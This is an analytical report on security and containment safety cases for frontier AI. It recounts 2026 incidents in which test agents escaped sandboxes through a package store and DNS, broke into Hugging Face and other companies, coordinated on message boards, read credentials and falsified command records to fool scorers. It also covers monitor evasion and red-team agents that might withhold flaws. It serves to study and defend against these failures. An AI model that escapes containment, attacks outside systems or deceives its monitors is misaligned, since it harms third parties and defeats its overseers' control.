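A more capable model may also attract stronger attackers. Anthropic left targeted state attacks out of ASL-3 because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That is a claim about the model, although it appears in a description of security measures. It may have been true of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5 was a significant advance in offensive hacking, a capability states want. Leaving states out therefore requires a new argument for each model.

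Attackers also improve, partly by using other companies' models. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, the time between the discovery of a software vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours now. RAND's SL3 benchmark reflects what criminal groups could do in 2024. If such groups can now do what only states could do then, a company that meets the benchmark may no longer meet the definition, even if its model has not changed. The replacement test does not catch this because it covers only changes to the company's own model.

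The need for secrecy can also disappear. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them. If others publish an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing the developer's, and the safety case can rely less on preventing theft.

A model could also try to steal its own weights or help someone else steal them. It runs on the servers that hold the weights and writes the replies that a thief would hide them in. An egress limit works against a model as it does against a human thief, provided the model can't change the limit. Since the July attack on Hugging Face, developers can't assume that this condition holds. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires hardware to enforce the limit, because software enforcement is not considered trustworthy at that level. Software limits may be adequate for a model with little hacking ability,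 but the developer has to retest them with each stronger model.

Even a perfect egress limit protects only large files. The ideas behind a model are much smaller, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions through its public interface, and preventing this requires other safeguards.

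### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn which safeguards a company claims to have, but seldom how well they work. Anthropic and OpenAI both have outside auditors certify their general information security. These certificates are reasonable evidence that a company runs the controls it describes, but they don't establish that the controls would stop a criminal syndicate from stealing a particular model. Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just above the 5% minimum it had anticipated, but staffing is a measure of effort rather than effectiveness.

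*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. The median was 21% for the part of the assessment that includes "containment measures", the paper's term for security against theft and against models copying themselves out.

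Under their standard, a company should not only list its controls but also set a measurable target for its safeguards at each level of danger, and use a risk model to show that meeting the target keeps the danger acceptable. They want this sufficiency claim in writing before the company needs it. The low scores mean that outsiders can't find such arguments in the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments and acknowledge that practice may differ, so the weights may still be well protected.

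Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that developers publish a fair amount about the controls themselves, such as access rules and bandwidth checks, but don't reveal who writes the policy behind each control and keeps it up to date. For an egress limit, that would be the person who decides whether one gigabyte a day is still low enough after a model has shrunk. Carlucci and colleagues add that such people may well exist inside the companies.

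Disputes about whether a developer's defences are sufficient are hard to settle without more evidence. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams", which Anthropic includes among the attackers it can stop, must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably could not stop those. The author sent Anthropic the argument a month or two before publishing it, and was unsure what to make of a note left in response by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief. The dispute is partly about what the claim covers, which Anthropic could clarify by specifying the attackers more precisely. The rest depends on details of its defences that Anthropic would be unwise to publish.

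Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. In 2024, Anthropic published only an outline of its planned controls to avoid helping attackers. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires companies to treat details of their weight security as sensitive. Companies with better protection may therefore be able to show the public less of their argument.

Confidential review is a reasonable compromise. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR then published its assessment of the evidence and of what Anthropic had redacted. A reviewer of weight security could check the egress arithmetic in the same way and confirm, for instance, that a theft would take at least a year even with 16-fold compression, without publishing the egress limit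 or the model's size.

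## The 2026 containment failures in AI evaluations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. Developers run such tests before release to learn how much damage a model could do. They switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because those would hide the model's abilities, and rely on containment instead.

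Containment failed in two ways. OpenAI had put a barrier between its agents and the internet, and the agents got through it. Irregular, a security company that ran tests for Anthropic and Meta, had left an internet connection open, although Anthropic had told its models that there wasn't one.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is given software with a known vulnerability and must build a working attack. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, but without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products.

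Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. All the agents could install software from a shared package store inside OpenAI's network. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in this store.

OpenAI dates the first signs of trouble to May in its technical report on the incident, which came out in August:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet for its task. It tried to get online through the package store and failed.
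- On 12 May, another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board.
- By 26 May, agents were getting online through the store. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.
- On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop.
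- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff found signs that someone had taken control of it, rebuilt it and closed the flaw that had made this possible.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet by six minutes past midnight (UTC).
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

They got in partly with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

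Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had got back online, because some of them were now attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

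OpenAI then stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. The company says the incident did not affect customer data. But within three hours of the alert on 19 July, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. A slower response could have given them time to interfere with the monitoring.

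### METR's review of the agents' behaviour

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 took part in the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

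Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, while OpenAI's own account is that they were trying to steal solutions. OpenAI was not checking how answers were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

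The agents also tried to fool the scorer by tampering with the records of their own work. METR found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. The examples it found were all small experiments, and the steps used to set up the deception were still visible. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which matters for safety cases because a developer would normally cite such logs as evidence that containment had held.

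METR acknowledges that it had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and that it can't rule out that the model misled it. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how effective the safeguards were. The review is still good evidence of how the agents behaved, but most public information about the barrier comes from OpenAI, which had outside advisers check its key findings.

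### Open connections in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems. All six were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular had built the environments.

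Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Together with Meta's disclosure of 5 August, this gives five known incidents:

| Model | Who was affected | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed third parties | Broke into their systems after it was unable to abort its task |
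| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data, over four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company, and other users of a public software library | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used the security company's credentials |
| Anthropic research model | A company unrelated to the exercise | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one application, then stopped when it realised the target was real |
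| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | An undisclosed company | Exploited a security flaw to get in |

When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Meta has said much less. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. According to Meta, the model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but attacked a real one whose website used the same name (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, in The Information, cited an unnamed source who said that the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta had neither confirmed this nor published a full incident report when EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation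 incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) appeared later in August. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers chose a name for the fictional target that matched a little-known real domain, which their background check had missed. The model's instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target inside Irregular's network, and nearly all runs stayed there. In a handful of runs, models searched the internet for the company and found the real one. Several customers' models attacked this domain. Irregular also ran the environment in a separate incident involving an OpenAI model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration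 and evidence*.

A single contractor's error made the same claim false for several developers at once, which nuclear engineers would call a common-cause failure. A regulator who compared the developers' safety cases might have found their agreement reassuring, even though they all depended on one company's settings.

The three companies assign responsibility differently. Meta pointed to Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if the fault were its own. Irregular attributed the choice of name to human error and promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. Anthropic and Irregular seem to have had no shared record of which connections were supposed to be open, so neither could have checked the system against one.

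The UK's AISI reported a different kind of incident in August, in which Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence maintainers of real open-source software during AISI's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. The model's misbehaviour therefore did not disprove any claim of containment.

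### An insufficient barrier and an absent one

In Irregular's tests, the configuration claim was false before any model ran. An engineer could have discovered this in a minute by trying to open a web page from inside the environment. Anthropic agrees that carefully checking every internet route beforehand would have helped.

Watching what models do is a much less reliable way to find an open connection. Irregular says that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 simulations would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident, and would otherwise have concluded that the environment was sealed.

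The engineer's check has to be repeated because configuration can change between runs. Irregular now also recommends rechecking the fictional names before each run, because people constantly register new domains and a name that matches nothing today may belong to a real company next month.

OpenAI's barrier would have passed this kind of inspection. An engineer who tried to open a web page from inside a sandbox would have failed, and the package store would have delivered packages as intended. The claim that failed was that the barrier was sufficient to contain the agents, whatever they did. To test that claim, OpenAI needed attackers about as skilled as the agents.

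The red team also needed enough agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would find a way out. A red team of 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of finding it, while a test with 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of an escape. One success can be enough, because the agent that finds the way out can tell the others. A realistic red team would therefore have to match the real test in the number of agents and the time they are allowed. It should also include some impossible tasks, since these drove the agents to look for a way out, and it would have to run where an escape could do no harm.

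OpenAI already had much of this evidence by accident. Its agents had got online in May and taken over the package store in June. After the crash in July, staff closed the flaw they had found and allowed the tests to resume. This restored a configuration claim about that flaw but did not show that the store had no others, which is what matters when agents search for flaws, as the arithmetic based on Littlewood and Rushby's bound shows. Under a safety case for the test, the takeover should have counted as refuting the sufficiency claim, and the test should have stayed closed until someone had attacked the rebuilt store.

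OpenAI's set-up also included a false configuration claim, that the agents were isolated from one another. They needed no exploit to set up the first message board because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for a file store. An engineer could have noticed this by reading the permissions. When OpenAI rebuilt the store, it took the shared credentials away from new jobs, but agents could still create folders, so they began writing messages in the folder names. METR understands that the software was never designed to stop its users from communicating.

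If Irregular's customers had found and closed the open connection, they would still have faced OpenAI's problem of keeping it closed against the next model. Irregular expects better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like its own today, but perhaps not as models grow stronger.

### Whether the set-up, the models or sandboxing was at fault

Careless set-up is enough to explain how the models in Irregular's tests got online. Anthropic wrote in its later assessment that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

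Carelessness also explains much of what happened at OpenAI, particularly how long it lasted. The alarms on 27 June and 5 July worked, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but admits that it had concentrated them on the models its staff use for coding and not on research work such as this test. The company estimates that if the current version of these monitors had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

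That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its detection methods after seeing the attack. Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents, with less reassuring results. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But the monitors that review chains of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A safety case that relies on such a monitor to make up for a weak barrier has to allow for the model misleading the monitor.

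Poor alignment helps explain why the models did harm once they were online. METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help their peers cheat. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for probing their surroundings, and that they probed more often as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

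In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access. But its later assessment found faults in the models themselves, which tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Mythos 5, for instance, noted that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

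Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence available to it, to test whether it would have stopped if it had been shown that the internet was real. Clearer signs of this made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

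Irregular doubts that the main incident reveals anything notable about any model, because the real company was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. This is a fair point about the models' skill, but not about their willingness to attack, which clearly varied.

Better alignment would have reduced the harm, but it would be a poor foundation for a containment claim. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic reran the same situation, the model carried on attacking in most cases. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is progress, but the rate is still too high for a developer to use the model as a second line of defence. Developers also can't assume that a new model will behave well in these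 tests, because they run them to find out what it will do.

The remaining explanation is that sandboxing itself has limits. An agent needs some outside services to do useful work, such as a source of software packages, and every service it can reach is a possible way out. OpenAI concluded that blocking agents' direct internet access was not enough when they could reach shared services with wider access than their own. Configuring the package store more carefully would not have removed a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer knew about.

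The most direct solution is to disconnect hacking tests from every outside network, much as RAND's highest security level does for model weights. This would have prevented all the break-ins at outside organisations, because they all depended on a network route. OpenAI did part of this after the incident. On 20 July it blocked all outbound connections from the affected research environment, and it later removed the package store from that environment, but another agent got round the company's network restrictions in September.

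Irregular argues against cutting off internet access in every test. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do in their hands, and the developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. A local copy of selected websites and packages could preserve some of the realism, but testers would have to choose the material in advance, and models often look for things that testers have not anticipated. When a test needs a live connection, the developer cannot claim containment, so its safety case has to rest on limits on where the model can connect and on people or monitors who can stop it in time.

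Disconnecting the cluster would also do little to protect the developer's own machines. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known operating system flaw to take control of a computer running the package store. Agents in a disconnected cluster could still attack the computers they share with other tests, or alter the results that staff take out of the cluster. Before each run, staff would also have to try to reach the outside from inside the cluster to verify that it was disconnected.

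## OpenAI's offline training environment and its safety-case guidelines

After the July break-in, OpenAI rebuilt the environment in which it trains and tests its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes an "offline world" surrounded by layers of isolation, and a campaign in which OpenAI's own models attacked those layers. OpenAI now uses the results of such attacks as evidence in the safety cases for its training runs. The layers can stay much the same from one model to the next, while OpenAI renews the evidence that they are strong enough.

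### Stored web pages in place of the internet

OpenAI's models have to learn to search, browse and use applications because customers will use them as agents. They now practise on a large store of web pages that the company has collected and indexed in advance. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep the browsers, coding environments and other tools they need, but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. The company says it doesn't need the live internet for training or for "most evaluation", so some tests may still use it. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained what would meet that condition.

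Three sets of barriers surround the agents, as OpenAI set out in November:

- Sandboxes restrict what the model is allowed to do.
- Virtual machines, which are simulated computers, separate the model's programs from the physical computer underneath.
- Network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the design rule behind the layers. Taking over a single workload or supporting service should not be enough for an attacker to reach the internet or another internal network. The package store of July would have broken this rule, since taking it over was enough to reach the internet.

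Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the cluster keeps some outside connections because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor its experiments. The configuration claim is therefore that only listed connections are open, which an engineer can check by trying others. The claim that agents can't use the listed connections is a sufficiency claim, and each connection added to the list makes it harder to support.

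Physically separating the data centres from all outside networks, or "air-gapping" them, would remove much of this doubt. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI's standard requires it always to be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". Slow, narrow access might not violate that wording, although such access led OpenAI to stop training in September.

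### The 35-second stop control

Control Room, the central service that gives research jobs permission to use a model, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code obtains a unique identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
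3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if it may.
4. If someone orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and denies its later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research jobs run on varied, frequently changing code, whereas the engines have a few uniform code paths. Like a reference monitor for tool calls, the design depends on complete mediation, so it would fail if someone ran a model on an engine outside the system. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for this.

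Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down or an attacker interferes with it, the engines refuse every request until it is working again. An engineer can test this with any model running by switching Control Room off. But an outage halts research, which gives staff a reason to ask for exceptions.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system orders the stop, so the figure excludes the time taken to notice a problem. CIOL also notes that the research process may continue after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent launched before the stop might therefore keep running, and the sandbox would still have to contain it. OpenAI has not released independent test results for the system.

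### Infrastructure layers and learned layers

OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so its safety cases also have to draw on monitoring and alignment training. These layers depend on models in different ways.

| Layer | Kind | How it depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored web content | Infrastructure | The content is fixed, but a skilled agent might attack the service that delivers it |
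| Sandboxes, virtual machines and perimeters | Infrastructure | The rules are fixed, but the skill needed to defeat them is not beyond every model |
| Control Room | Infrastructure | It can stop any model, but the order may come from a monitor that is itself a model |
| Activation classifiers, reviewer models and investigative agents | Learned | OpenAI has to measure their error rates again for each new model |
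| Alignment training | Learned | The evidence covers only the model that OpenAI tested |

OpenAI estimated in August that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as generating the model output they check. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires the monitors during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. According to Business Today, when OpenAI replayed the July attack with the new monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox.

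OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and its leaders want the first capability threshold in their proposed standards to focus on this problem, as InfoCom reports. The monitors are meant to make up for the limits of sandboxing, but a more capable model weakens both. For example, if the barriers stop 99% of escape attempts and the monitors catch 90% of the rest, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. If a stronger model reduces these figures to 90% and 50%, one attempt in 20 does, or 50 times as many. A safety case based on tests of each layer against a different generation of model would miss this combined effect.

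### The DNS incident of 20 September

OpenAI was already using its offline training environment when one of its research models got out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers.

Diario TI reports that an agent in training had to work out who wrote a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to reach search engines directly failed. It then discovered that the environment's DNS resolver, the service that looks up addresses for domain names, was forwarding queries to the outside. Such queries can also carry data, and the agent used them to put questions to a public chatbot. The "ping" flaw in Claude Code relied on the same feature of DNS.

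OpenAI's monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The system should have stopped the run automatically but did not. Staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours after the first unauthorised connection, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and resumed reinforcement learning 11 days later, on 1 October.

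The block on direct web access and the monitors, which are a learned safeguard, worked on this occasion, but two infrastructure safeguards, the DNS restriction and the automatic stop, failed. The usual argument for infrastructure might lead someone to expect the opposite.

Both failures involved false claims about configuration, which engineers could have caught without using a model. They could have found the first by looking up an unapproved name from inside the sandbox, and the second by staging an alert. Configuration claims are easy to check, but they should be trusted only after someone has checked them. OpenAI had been hardening this environment for two months, and its resolver still forwarded queries.

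Staff also responded slowly. The alert was genuine, but the run continued for more than two hours after it, past the 30 minutes that the August rule allows for ruling out a false positive. Either the alert did not rank as critical, or staff wrongly dismissed it or missed the deadline. If the automatic stop had taken effect 35 seconds after the first alert, the agent would have had outside access for less than 16 minutes instead of about 150.

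OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and limited DNS queries to approved names and record types. It also says it will not resume training that model. A second block helps only if it does not share the first one's flaws. For example, if engineers copied one faulty list of approved names into both layers, both would let the same query through.

The agent looked for a way out only after its search tool failed, much as impossible tasks led the agents in July to look for ways to cheat. A store of web pages will always lack some of the pages an agent looks for, so OpenAI can expect models to keep probing the boundaries of the offline environment during ordinary training, even when nobody has asked them to attack it.

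### Attacks by models on copies of the infrastructure

After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its barriers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that the agents ran on some of the company's most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unreleased internal model. They worked in parallel and cooperated in trying to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens in total.

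The agents attacked purpose-built, isolated copies of the research infrastructure. OpenAI gave them the source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. A model in training would normally have to work these things out for itself, so a barrier that survives this test has some safety margin. The result also doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. That matters because the agents in July obtained hundreds of passwords and keys from OpenAI's cloud systems, and future ones might obtain source code too.

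Some tests began with the inner layers already defeated, placing the agent outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the computer it ran on, to see whether it could still reach the internet. These tests check the August design rule directly. They also produce far more evidence about the outer layer. If one agent in 1,000 gets through the inner layers, a test with 1,000 agents yields about one attack on the outer layer, whereas starting them all outside the sandbox yields 1,000.

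The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services. They exploited these to break out of sandboxes, move between systems and connect to the internet. Some agents also passed messages between environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it patched software, tightened network restrictions and told the relevant maintainers and suppliers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

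OpenAI concluded overall that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open routes that take effort to exploit and routes that the monitors would notice. The claim about the barriers therefore depends partly on learned monitors, and OpenAI would have to reconsider it after retraining the monitors or if a new model were better at hiding its actions.

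Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. This is encouraging but could mislead. Suppose a system has 50 flaws and current models can find 40 of them. As engineers fix those 40, the rate of discovery will fall towards zero, even though ten flaws remain that a better model could find. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about yet.

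Testing on a copy also assumes that the copy matches the real system. If somebody changes a setting in the real cluster but not in the copy, no test will detect the change, however many tokens the attackers use. The safety case therefore needs a configuration claim that the two are the same in every respect that matters, supported by evidence recent enough to cover the run.

OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power for continuous attacks of this kind and made them "part of the safety cases" for frontier training and evaluation, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This builds the replacement test into the approval process, because each run needs fresh evidence from attackers at the new level of skill. For the claim to be meaningful, the safety case also has to specify in advance which results would block a run. Otherwise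 a team could patch each successful escape and proceed without showing that the next attempt would fail. OpenAI staff did much the same when they repaired the package store in July.

### Containment in the September guidelines

A model keeps changing after managers approve its training run, and OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September ask developers to keep attacking the containment as it does. The Indian Express reports the main containment provisions:

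- Developers should invest heavily in sandboxes and in the infrastructure that hosts them.
- They should repeatedly attack the sandboxes, infrastructure and outer perimeter with checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from partway through training. A safety analysis should come first.
- They should do the same to every service the model could touch during training, such as the store of web pages.
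- They should keep the records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter, for example in storage that allows data to be written only once.

Checkpoints are the best available attackers because they come from the model that the barriers have to contain. Testing them also gives early warning, since the developer can stop the run before the model is finished if a checkpoint from halfway through can escape from the copy. But a test of one checkpoint is weak evidence about a checkpoint that has trained for another week, so the developer has to choose and justify an interval between tests. A shorter interval gives the model less time to improve between tests.

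The provision on services covers the weakness behind both escapes from OpenAI's training environment. The package store and the DNS resolver both served agents inside the network and had a route outside it. An engineer can list such services from the network configuration without knowing anything about the model, but concluding that an agent can't exploit them requires running the attacks.

Write-once storage addresses a smaller part of its problem. It prevents anyone from editing a record afterwards, even by accident, including staff. But it would also have preserved the agents' falsified command records from July. A stored record is good evidence only if something outside the agent's control creates it, such as the software that carries out the commands.

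A misaligned model could influence its successors even without internet access, because developers often use a model's output to train or grade other models. IT之家 reports that another of OpenAI's guidelines calls for training processes that make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model, so that developers can remove the effects. This tracing is an infrastructure safeguard, although someone still has to recognise that the model was misaligned.

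### Unverified fixes and reliance on models

Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from OpenAI. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and that they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Diario TI points out that public records confirm some repairs to open-source software but can't establish that the whole arrangement works.

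OpenAI has reason to take the repairs seriously, since another escape would do it serious harm. But an outside reviewer can provide evidence that the company can't, by repeating the original attacks on the repaired system and then trying variations. The failed repair of the package store in July shows why such testing matters. Until someone independent has done it, a safety case should treat the fixes as claims by the developer. The reviewers would not need to publish the details.

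A harder problem is who will do the security work in future. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. It reasoned that safeguards have to grow with the capability of the models they contain, and that using models is crucial for this. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in October that tools built around OpenAI's hacking models "have secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted".

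The argument is strong. Human attackers could not have carried out the autumn campaign at the same scale, or even read the results. Two hundred billion tokens are about 150 billion words, which would take one person about 5,000 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. Even if 99% of the text was repetition, the rest would take 50 years. A company that refused to use models for defence would face attackers with no such restriction.

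But it makes infrastructure claims depend on models again, more for some tasks than for others. If a model proposes a firewall rule, an engineer can read and test the rule, which will keep working after OpenAI has retired the model. If a model reports a flaw, an engineer can run the attack and see whether it succeeds. In both cases the evidence no longer depends on the model that produced it. But if a model reports that no flaws remain, nobody can confirm this except by searching again, and the report may be wrong because the model lacked the skill or withheld something.

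A red-team agent might leave a flaw unreported if it expected another model to benefit. There is some reason to worry about this. In July, OpenAI's agents joined an attack because they thought it would help their peers, even though they recognised it as wrong. There is no public evidence that agents withheld flaws in the autumn tests, and they did report many. But if a sufficiency claim rests on their failure to find more, the developer has to vouch for the red-team agents' behaviour as well as the contained model's.

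Developers can reduce this dependence by secretly planting flaws in the copy and counting how many the agents report. If the agents report 18 of 20, they probably find about 90% of flaws of that kind. This would detect agents that lack skill or generally hold back, but not an agent that reports every planted flaw and conceals a real one. Developers could also use attackers built on another company's model, which would be less likely to share the same blind spots or aims, but OpenAI would have to give that model access to its source code.

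They can also keep the most important barriers simple. If a model writes a large, intricate security system, people may need other models to check it. But engineers can read the whole of a short program that refuses every connection outside an approved list, or software can verify it with a mathematical proof. Engineers can check such a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. The proof still has to cover the right property, which means accounting for connections such as the name lookup that was overlooked in September.

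## Restricted release, account bans and rate limits

Developers try to isolate a model during training, but selling access exposes it to customers, some of whom will want help with weapons or hacking. A developer can choose who gets an account, limit how many requests each account can send, and ban customers who break the rules. These measures don't need machine learning, but how much harm they prevent depends on what an attacker gains from each answer.

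### A safety case that measures delay

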